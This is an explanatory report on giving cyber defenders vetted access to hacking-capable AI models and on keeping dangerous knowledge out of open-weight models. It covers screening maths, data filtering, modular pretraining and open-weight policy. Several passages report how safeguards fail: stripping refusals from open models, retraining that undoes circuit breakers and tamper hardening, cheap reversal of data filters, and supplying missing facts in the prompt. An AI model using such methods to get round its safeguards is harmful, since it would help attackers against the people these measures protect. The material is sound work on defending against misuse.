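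The right level of access also depends on how much harm a break-in would cause and whether the defender's staff could use the model safely. A break-in at a large cloud company or a small water company could do serious harm. The cloud company has plenty of experts, but the water company may have nobody who can act on the model's findings. The water company therefore probably needs a finished service instead of direct access to the model.

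The same researchers warned against refusing these capabilities to everyone, because attackers may get similar ones from open models or by stealing a closed model, leaving defenders with nothing comparable. They also expected developers to prefer the least restrictive level of access once open models had caught up, so their scheme is compatible with open weights for all but the most dangerous capabilities.

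### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic at first set fairly strict limits on access. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and did not plan to release the model to the public. In June it admitted 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

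Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 made the new model broadly available that month but blocked security work that could also help attackers. Anyone can still use Anthropic's public models to review their own code, fix known flaws and sort through security alerts.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously given approved security teams looser safeguards on less capable models. The combined programme has three tiers, and every tier includes the latest Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the checks for each:

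- For Defense Access, individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details. Everyone describes the work they plan to do, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- For Red Team Access, organisations must also prove that they test security for a living or have a team that does. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Users undergo background checks. The target is two weeks, though heavy demand has made reviews slower.
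- For Specialized Access, organisations must explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and sets no deadline. Existing Glasswing members moved to this tier.

Anthropic normally keeps records of what approved users do to look for misuse. In every tier, it forbids extortion and the mass destruction of data.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI let individuals apply from an early stage. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added higher levels for people who could prove they were defenders. The programme now operates as Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red.

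Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. Red is for businesses, and OpenAI considers their identity, their intended use and how much they could strengthen security more widely. Paying for a contract does not guarantee approval.

The table shows what each company offered at the end of November 2026.

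| Level | Who can apply | What approved users get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Fewer blocks on investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Defensive work plus authorised test attacks and exploit writing |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 people | The fewest blocks, for testing systems such as power grids and flight software |
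| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals, businesses and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained for security work |

Users need a separate approval, on top of Red, to access GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November. OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability "Critical", the same level as GPT-6 Astra's. Neither programme's rules give a date for releasing the restricted skills to the public.

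### How much does approval change?

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated hacking operations, five times each, under each tier's safeguards. For users without approval, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first request. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

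ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6 percent of the time without safeguards. An attacker who obtained Red Team Access would therefore have almost the model's full ability on tasks like these, although Anthropic still blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware. At that level of access, safety depends mainly on vetting users before granting access and detecting misuse afterwards.

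OpenAI measured a similar jump between Blue and Red. It sent its models requests to combine several exploits, get around logins and gain higher privileges on a computer. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which only Red customers can use, completed 95 percent of them. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2 percent for Blue users and 1.5 percent for everyone else, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*. Blue approval gives users more help with ordinary defensive work, but it made almost no difference on these tasks.

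Some security researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who remove the safeguards from open models (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, 2026). The complaint is reasonable for researchers who have to prove that a flaw is dangerous before a software company will fix it. They can also run an open model without safeguards, but it will probably be several months behind GPT-6 Cyber.

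### Sharing the results instead of the model

A developer can also give defenders a model's output without letting them prompt the model directly. Anthropic now uses Mythos inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and lists flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI both let approved security companies build their models into products on similar terms.

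Offering the capability as a ready-made product could help many more defenders, since a hospital is more likely to buy a security product than to employ people who can direct a hacking model. It also makes screening customers less important, because a criminal who buys the product gets only a list of flaws in code they already have. That list is still useful to a criminal if the code belongs to someone else, so Anthropic limits the scans to code that the customer owns. However, a ready-made product does only what its designer planned, so it may not help during an unfamiliar attack.

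### A worked example of screening

Suppose 50,000 people apply for access and 50 of them are malicious. The check catches 95 percent of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5 percent of the honest ones:

attackers approved = 50 × 0.05 = 2.5

defenders refused = 49,950 × 0.05 ≈ 2,500

So two or three attackers get in, and the developer turns away about 2,500 defenders. Because honest applicants outnumber malicious ones by 999 to one, about 98 percent of the people it refuses are honest, even though the check is right 95 percent of the time.

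Letting people reapply helps attackers as well as honest applicants. Anthropic allows a new application after seven days. If everyone refused in the example reapplied once, and the second check made its mistakes independently of the first, only about 125 defenders would remain shut out, but about five attackers would have access. In practice the mistakes would probably not be independent, because a volunteer with no certificates or company registration will fail the same test twice, and a criminal with a convincing front company may pass at the first attempt.

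Whether two or three attackers are too many depends on what they can do. In cybersecurity, the developer can monitor and close their accounts, and the approved defenders may already have repaired many of the flaws. Publishing the weights would have given the model permanently to all 50 attackers, and to criminals who would never have risked applying, so screening looks much better by comparison. The same error rate would be far more dangerous in biology, where a single attacker could cause a pandemic. Anthropic's biology safeguards stay the same for users it approves for cybersecurity work.

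### Who counts as a defender?

d/acc writers want protection that does not depend on a central authority, but in these programmes two companies decide who is a defender. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed identity check or explain the reasons for it. Anthropic can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Both companies need some freedom to act quickly against a suspected criminal, but a defender whom they suspect by mistake could lose an important tool in the middle of an attack.

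Outsiders also struggle to judge whether the programmes work. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic withheld the details of its results and in effect asked people to trust it. He said that almost none of the flaws its partners had found by June had been fixed, and he disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

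Small defenders are at a disadvantage even if nobody means to exclude them. Individuals cannot apply for the higher levels of either programme, although independent researchers find many serious flaws. The forum essay *The dual-use gap* points out that small organisations, volunteer maintainers and local governments may lack both access to better tools and the expertise to use them. Anthropic has since set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Under *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services. Credits are of little use to a town with no security staff, so the training may matter more.

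Foreign defenders can also be denied access because of where they live or their nationality. The UK's AI Security Institute received early access to Mythos, and Anthropic and OpenAI both offered access to the European Union, but Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) noted in June that the rest of the world was excluded. At about the same time, Anthropic paused a rollout after the US government barred foreign nationals from using the company's restricted models, according to R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New*. Anthropic was expanding access again by August. Still, a hospital in Kenya or Brazil could lose its defenses because of a decision in Washington. OpenAI's programme for individuals is also unavailable in some regions because of its identity requirements.

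Buterin feared that liability rules would lead to identity checks and the exclusion of whole regions, among other harms. He argues that when people cannot trust technology, they fall back on "fundamentally exclusionary social trust models", as CryptoRank quoted him. His example was the Covid-19 vaccines, which rich countries secured in 2021 while most poor countries waited for years. Giving a bug-finding model to large American companies first repeats that pattern, and a company that can withhold the model has the kind of power that Nielsen saw in the owner of a vaccine.

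Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt think the companies' efforts are too limited and propose that the US government lead a differential access programme. This might give defenders published rules and a way to appeal, and it could reach public services that companies have little reason to help. But it would not help a foreign hospital that the US government distrusts. Buterin also fears governments with military interests more than he fears companies.

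### Could a deposit replace an identity check?

In February 2026, Buterin and Davide Crapis proposed a way to control abuse of AI services without identifying users, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik’s ZK API Proposal Aims to Make Ethereum the Home for AI*. A user would pay a deposit once and could then send thousands of requests that the provider could not link to each other. Someone who abused the service would lose the deposit. The method relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person prove a fact, such as having paid, without revealing anything else.

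The proposal was about access to AI in general, and it would be a poor substitute for vetting the users of a hacking model. A criminal who expects to steal $100,000 will risk a $1,000 deposit, while a deposit large enough to deter them would exclude most volunteers. The provider would also have to recognise abuse from single requests. Professional testers routinely ask how to exploit a particular flaw, and the warning sign is often the pattern of requests over a week, which this method deliberately hides. The method could work well for ordinary uses where a mistake does little harm.

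### Can the control be temporary?

Supporters of differential access can reasonably reply to d/acc writers that defenders need only a head start. Anthropic presents Glasswing as a period for defenders to find and repair flaws before similar models reach the public or criminals. The independent software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary because the software industry needed time to prepare. On this view, central control lasts only while it is useful, and wide release follows.

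Access has widened since April, when about 50 organisations chosen by Anthropic could use Mythos. By October any individual with a record of reporting flaws could apply to use a newer version for defensive work. OpenAI now gives its Blue users fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol than it gives the public, but it offers looser safeguards on the newest models mainly to Red customers.

However, each new model starts the process again. If every model stayed restricted for six months, defenders outside the programme would always be six months behind those inside it, even though the restrictions on each model were temporary. The companies would also keep the power to choose who gets access for as long as they kept making better models. Access to Mythos widened through a larger approval system, but it still required approval.

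Open models do more than any company promise to make the control temporary. Once Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, a defender whom Anthropic had refused could download a fairly strong substitute for Mythos Preview. A d/acc supporter could therefore accept vetted defenders using a closed model some months before everybody gets an open one. They could reasonably ask for a fixed end date, or a rule that the restrictions end when an open model catches up. They might also want someone other than the developer to decide. Anthropic itself has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large cybersecurity projects of this kind.

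No prominent d/acc writer appears to have accepted this arrangement, and Buterin's statements suggest he opposes it. He wants time to check old code, which is also Anthropic's reason for giving defenders a head start. But his support for Moonshot's decision on Kimi 3.1 showed that he would rather developers withhold a dangerous skill from everyone than choose who may have it. ForkLog reported that he also wants people to be able to use remote models anonymously.

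His preference is fairer, but it does not remove the gatekeepers. As long as Anthropic and OpenAI sell hacking skills to approved customers, each open developer that leaves those skills out prolongs those customers' advantage. Withholding the skills from everyone would require the closed developers to stop selling them too, and defenders would then have to check the old code with weaker tools.

Differential access is easiest to reconcile with d/acc when the developer restricts the model but everyone can use what it produces. OpenAI spent $1.2 million using GPT-6 Cyber to look for flaws in Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and prepared fixes for its maintainers. Once the maintainers publish a fix, anyone can install it, including a volunteer whom OpenAI denied access to the model or a hospital in a country OpenAI does not serve. This approach does not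 help with private software, which only its owner can offer for checking, and it depends on OpenAI choosing to spend the money.

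## Can an open model be made to serve defense but not attack?

OpenAI shared the fixes it prepared for Linux but did not release the model. A developer that publishes weights releases everything the model can do, so it has to decide beforehand what the model should be unable to do. Ordinary refusals are not enough, because people can cheaply remove them from an open model and keep most of its abilities. Researchers have therefore tried leaving dangerous subjects out of the training text, training models to resist later changes, and confining dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove. d/acc writers generally prefer to avoid the problem by spreading protective products rather than general-purpose models.

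### Leaving dangerous subjects out of the training text

A language model that never reads about dangerous virology should know little about it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They searched the training text for a list of suspicious terms. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of them, about 8 percent of the main collection. Another version used a small AI classifier to check the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restore those it judged harmless. This screening took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

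The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but they scored at about the level of chance on the biology test that was hardest to answer by guesswork. The test used harmless questions as a proxy for knowledge about weapons. O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on scientific papers about the missing subject, as an attacker might. The models substantially resisted this retraining through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much as the safeguards that developers add after training could withstand.

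Filtering training data works better for removing facts than for removing attitudes. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts from a few documents to help with a weapon, but needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a criminal's request. A filtered model may therefore agree to help with a weapon but not know how. Filtering probably can't do much about fraud, which depends more on fluent writing than on rare facts.

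A dangerous paragraph may sit in an otherwise harmless document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few to have dangerous skills worth measuring, so they used medicine as a substitute for a dangerous subject. On medical text, their largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to about a 30-fold reduction in computation. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects, and the effect of filtering grew as the models got larger.

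### Training a model to resist changes

Other safeguards are meant to suppress dangerous knowledge after the model has learned it. Circuit breaking, for example, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking was about as effective as filtering until the model was retrained. It then failed quickly, even if the retraining had nothing to do with biology. A business that retrained such a model on its own documents could remove the safeguard by accident.

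In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, including several hardened against tampering, and found that the hardening largely failed. They also noted that researchers who propose such safeguards often report far more resistance than outside testers find.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology. They had an AI rewrite scientific papers to contain errors and mixed them into the data for the last phase of training. They found no convincing evidence that this improved on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test.

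Intervening throughout the original training has worked better. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that used some of the removed text to make the model slightly worse at predicting such text. Their largest model, with about a billion weights, then needed 2.1 million tokens of retraining on medical papers to match an unfiltered model, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone.

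The method barely affected the model's performance on general text, but it somewhat worsened performance on biology, the subject closest to medicine. On the researchers' scale, the model's error rose by 0.59 on biology questions and by 4.09 on medical questions. Filtering alone raised the biology error by 0.44.

Twenty times as much retraining is a large improvement, but 2.1 million tokens is still only about 0.01 percent of the model's original training text. The 2.1 million tokens also aren't comparable with O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts ordinary medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues tested specialised facts.

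### A part that the developer can withhold

A filtered model is as unhelpful to a vaccine researcher as to a terrorist. A developer could train an unfiltered model for the researcher, but each extra version would need its own expensive training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a way to get many versions from one run. Most of them work at the technology company AE Studio, and two are at Anthropic. Their method works as follows:

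- Each layer of the network gets a large main part and a small extra module for every sensitive subject.
- When the training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, but the main part learns from it only about half the time.
- When the text is ordinary, the main part always learns from it. The system sometimes switches on a random module as well, so that the main part gets used to working with or without the modules.
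- After training, the developer can delete the virology module, and much of the model's knowledge of virology disappears with it.

The method was tested on a model with 800 million weights and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. With four modules that can each be on or off, one training run gives 16 possible versions. The versions tested performed about as well as separately filtered models, which took five times as much computing to train. The results held for models with 50 million to five billion weights.

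Modular training reduced ordinary ability only slightly. In Roland and colleagues' smaller experiment on children's stories, the modular model did as well on general text as a normal model that had completed 94 percent of its training. Separately filtered models reached 96 percent. In a variant of this experiment, the modular model's figure was about 88 percent, and it stayed there as the researchers increased the number of modules from four to 20.

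The modular method also works better with imperfect labels, which matters because a developer can't expect to find every passage about virology in trillions of words. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, filtered models learned as much about the forbidden subjects as a normal model does in 85 percent of its training, compared with 60 percent for the modular model. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in a subject, similar unlabelled text mostly changes the module instead of the main part. Even so, the modular model still learned a lot about the forbidden subjects.

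In their test of hostile retraining, the model without its modules resisted about as well as a filtered one. But they used only about half a million tokens per subject, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and described this as the budget of an attacker with limited resources. They expect one with more to recover some of the missing ability.

In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei mentioned this research as a promising way to make open models safer. A developer could publish the weights without the virology module and give approved laboratories access to the full model on its own servers. Everyone would get a useful open model, but the developer would still decide who counts as a defender in biology.

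### Which skills can developers separate?

Some biological knowledge separates cleanly from the rest. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein, and developers typically publish their weights. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, several of them from the UK's AI Security Institute, trained such models with and without proteins from viruses.

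Increasing the size from eight million to three billion weights made the unfiltered models much better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models, trained without viral proteins, gained only 36 percent of that improvement for viral proteins, but 99 percent for all others. A medical company studying human proteins would therefore lose almost nothing by using the filtered model. However, the loss was greatest for viruses that infect humans, the ones vaccine designers care about most.

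Hacking is much harder to separate from legitimate work, because repairing a software flaw and exploiting it both require understanding it. Roland and colleagues put cybersecurity papers in a removable module but left ordinary programming in the main part of the model. They measured how well the model predicted the text of such papers, not whether it could break into a computer, so their result doesn't show that deleting the module would stop an attack. They acknowledged that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate a dangerous skill from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

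This is a problem for the approach Buterin endorsed when Moonshot left advanced offensive hacking out of the training data for Kimi 3.1. If the model is excellent at programming, it may work out much of what the company left out. If Moonshot filtered so strictly that the model can't do this, it is probably worse at finding and fixing bugs. Removing only the skill of turning flaws into working attacks might be a middle course, but defenders sometimes need a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious, as the complaints about OpenAI's Blue programme showed.

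### How much would this slow an attacker?

The computing is cheap for an attacker who already has suitable text. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100. It cost less than $80 to restore what their own largest protein model had lost, using mostly public protein sequences. They concluded that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that society may also have to control access to the models or to the most dangerous data.

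Finding the right text may be the greater obstacle in other fields. O'Brien and colleagues noted that the harmless research material they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to create. Dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble, though they admitted that nobody knows how good it would have to be. A novice would struggle to assemble it, but could download the result once a capable group had published it.

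An attacker can also supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 biology questions along with passages that contained the answers, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made this attack harder, but none of the defenses withstood a combination of attacks. The researchers argued that the model adds little when the information is easy to find, since a person could read the same passage. That argument is weaker for a strong model, which could explain a paper that the person could not understand alone.

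The same weakness is useful to defenders, because a vaccine laboratory could download a filtered model and supply its own papers without asking permission. Experts who already have good sources would gain more from this than amateurs who don't know what to look for, which is roughly the imbalance d/acc writers want.

Results from small models may not carry over to the most capable ones. Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that the gap in forbidden knowledge between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models grew. Maiwald and colleagues also found that restoring this knowledge to their largest model took at least three times as much computing as restoring it to one about a fifth the size. These trends are encouraging, but the largest language model in any of the studies had 6.9 billion weights, about a fifth as many as the one Buterin ran on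 his laptop. It could answer single questions but had no training as a chatbot. A far more capable model might be able to reason its way to missing facts or search for them itself. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) listed 16 unsolved problems in making open models safer and found little research on tools designed for such models.

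A developer could check a filtered model by attacking it before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But even a perfect filter achieves little once a rival has published an equally capable model without one. Filtering is most valuable in the models that first reach a dangerous level, where it could give defenders some extra months to prepare.

### Spreading protective products instead

Petropoulos and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss safeguards built into open models, but they also want societies to become more resilient, because powerful general-purpose tools will always have some harmful uses. Most of Buterin's proposals focus on resilience. An air cleaner or a program that spots fraudulent messages is far less useful to an attacker than a general model, so its maker can give it to everyone without first deciding whom to trust.

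In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues set out the principle behind this, which they called differential technology development. Building on the older idea behind the "differential" in d/acc, they argued that governments and funders should consider how technologies affect one another and try to influence the order in which they arrive. They distinguished technologies that defend against a danger, make a dangerous technology safer, or offer a less risky substitute. Governments have deliberately promoted low-emission energy, for example, as a substitute.

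The order in which technologies arrive matters even if they all arrive eventually. A city is safer if it has air cleaners before an open model can help someone make a virus. This principle is easier to apply to a product that does one job than to a general model whose uses nobody fully knows.

The table compares the main products that Buterin discusses.

| Product | What an attacker could gain from having it | Where a general model might help |
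|---|---|---|
| Air cleaning | Almost nothing | Designing better equipment |
| Formally verified software | Very little | Writing the code and proving it correct |
| Detection of unknown viruses | Some idea of what escapes detection | Interpreting genetic material that nobody has seen before |
| Personal scam checker | A way to see which messages it flags | Recognising new kinds of scam |

The evidence on air cleaning is uneven, and even perfect software may run on a chip that somebody has tampered with. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin therefore wanted the same standards for hardware, and cited IRIS, a project that aims to make chips easier to verify. He expected manufacturers to build critical components so that others could check them at each stage. The same technology could also support his emergency brake by helping governments verify a treaty on advanced chips.

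Message Checker, the Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's own phone, is an example of a personal defense. A fraudster who downloads it learns at most which of their messages it catches, and can't use it to write a better one. Buterin thought scam protection could attract paying customers, an advantage over clean air in schools. But he described existing efforts as scattered pilots and gave no figures for how many scams the app prevents.

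### Do protective products still need general models?

Checking a link against a list of known frauds takes very little intelligence. Recognising a new scam is harder, because the program has to understand what the sender wants and whether the story makes sense for the person receiving it. Buterin hopes scam-detection apps will become more personal and more powerful. His eventual aim is an analyst almost as capable as a superhuman persuader, which would itself have to be a general model.

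Other defensive tools are also built on general models. *RedSage* (2026) describes a cybersecurity assistant made by further training a language model on about 11.7 billion tokens of security text selected from a public collection of web pages. Claude Security depends on Mythos. If makers of defensive tools need strong general models, spreading the tools doesn't settle who should have the models. A maker that relies on a closed model leaves its customers dependent on that model's owner, while putting the model on customers' own devices effectively publishes the weights.

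The dependence matters less for some products. A scam checker doesn't need virology, so its maker could build it on a small open model trained without material on dangerous viruses. Attackers who extracted that model from the app would get little help from it in making a biological weapon. Products like this are probably the best use of filtered open models, and they would give people the private assistant Buterin wants for many everyday purposes.

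An AI that finds software bugs needs the skills that a filter would remove, so its maker has to choose between a weaker tool and one that also helps attackers. Virus detection is an intermediate case. Standard software can compare a sample with known sequences, but a laboratory that wants an AI to judge whether an unfamiliar virus is dangerous needs a model that understands viruses. The laboratory could supply its own data to a filtered model, as a vaccine laboratory could, or retrain the model. If neither worked well enough, it would have to ask a developer for the full version and pass the developer's checks.

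## Should the release of dangerous open models be restricted?

Even if developers filter their training data, someone may still train a model that could help a novice make a pandemic virus and want to publish its weights. Hardly anyone openly calls for a ban on all open models. People disagree about what governments should do about the dangerous ones, and whether to act before anyone is hurt.

### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

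Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the fullest case for nonproliferation. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their strategy has three pillars:

- **Deterrence** restrains rival states. If one state tries to dominate the others with AI, they can sabotage its project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, missiles. The authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.
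- **Nonproliferation** deals with terrorists, who are too unpredictable to deter. States therefore have to limit what terrorists can do.
- **Competitiveness** means building up a country's own economy and armed forces, for example by making AI chips at home.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that everyone should have a dual-use technology if it favours defenders, but that states should limit its spread if it favours attackers and the harm could grow into a catastrophe. They consider cases in between debatable. This is close to Buterin's test, but they expect AI to favour attackers in the areas that matter most. Defences against a new virus take longer to make than the virus does, and the operators of power grids and water systems often install software updates years late, because their equipment cannot be shut down or its maker has gone out of business. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that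 frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an international agreement not to publish the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. It argues that publishing the weights of a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction could be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower. Companies would protect their weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, but not against the most capable spy agencies, because the paper argues that this would take years and drive away foreign researchers. It also proposes that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences and would report every resale, and chips could check which country they were in and shut down if someone moved them without permission.

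Like Buterin, they prefer liability to licensing. He would place liability mainly on users, whereas they would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its AI to cause serious harm. A developer that published weights could then be liable for what a stranger did with an altered copy, which might discourage publication even without a ban.

Their best argument is that groups no longer need a state's support to make mass-casualty weapons. In 1995 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues say the cult had limited expertise. A similar group using an open model with an expert virologist's knowledge might do far more damage, and nobody could revoke its access to the model.

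The most serious objection is Toner's argument that a given capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce, so controls on chips and weights only buy time. It is also hard to define when a model counts as an expert virologist. If the test is answering written questions better than experts do, the best closed models passed it some time ago, and RAND's researchers think several open models are comparable to them. If the test is enabling novices to succeed in a laboratory, the only large trial found no clear effect. Countries could therefore sign the agreement and disagree about whether it already applied.

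The United States is restricting access to advanced chips, although the restrictions target China and other rival states. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, a rule issued in November 2026 requires suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to data centers that rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 330 advanced Nvidia chips provide. An analyst quoted in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* expects the rule to end most of the remote access Chinese laboratories have relied on. The same article reports that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

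The rule could delay the next dangerous open model, but it would not affect someone using an existing one, which takes perhaps eight chips. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

### Preparing for misuse instead

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, think a defense with a single chokepoint is brittle. They first set out their alternative in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They defended it in a 2026 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary government action.

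Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of predicted rather than demonstrated harm, burdens companies rather than the criminals who misuse their products, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They don't reject such measures outright, but they want stronger reasons for more extraordinary ones.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best argument against restriction is that nonproliferation would have to keep expanding. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on enriched uranium, which is difficult to produce. AI has no equivalent, and competitors catch up within months. A government determined to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and might end up approving every release. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop.

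Opponents of restrictions point to the American government's attempt in the 1990s to control encryption software, which it feared would protect criminals. Officials restricted exports, proposed giving police a secret means of access, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive branch decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

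Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on resilience. They want AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, rewards for reporting security flaws beyond those in technology companies' products, and tighter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They note that programs far better than people at finding software flaws have been free to download for years, and that defenders made them standard tools. They admit that a painful period came first, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites on the early internet.

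That precedent is less reassuring for biological attacks. Engineers repaired the websites within days, but a pandemic can kill millions of people before a vaccine arrives. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and skill, and that governments can act now to make each of these harder to get.

The strongest reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is their own view that the US government is bad at getting legislators, agencies and local authorities to cooperate and spend money, which resilience requires. Recent budgets support that view. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency that protects American infrastructure from cyberattacks, $77 million (about 3 percent) more than the year before. The proposal also sets aside at least $5 million for AI-assisted security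 testing.

The two camps disagree less about short delays than about permanently denying access. Kapoor and Narayanan regard export controls on chips as a modest measure and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time, but they object to treating a few months' delay as the main defense.

### Waiting for demonstrated harm

Microsoft's letter of 24 July 2026 conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and tie protections to demonstrated harms. It also asked for more computing power for startups and researchers, and public investment in shared data and testing tools. It distinguished ordinary distillation from unlawful copying of closed models, which it said narrower laws and contracts could handle.

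The letter's best argument, which d/acc writers share, is that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If a few companies provide all the capable AI, each is a single point of failure. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, goes further and argues that the greater danger at present is the harm government restrictions would do to innovation and liberty.

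Many signatories also have a commercial interest. They include the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Intel, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Palantir, which Buterin named when he worried about governments relying on one security contractor. Anthropic did not sign. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) observes that Nvidia benefits when many companies train models and none is big enough to design its own chips. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, is just as suspicious of everyone else's interests, including his own, because open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and academics like him need them for research.

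Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute made a similar point about the closed developers in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, although he thought many of their fears were sincere. These interests are a good reason to want independent evidence, but they don't show which side is right.

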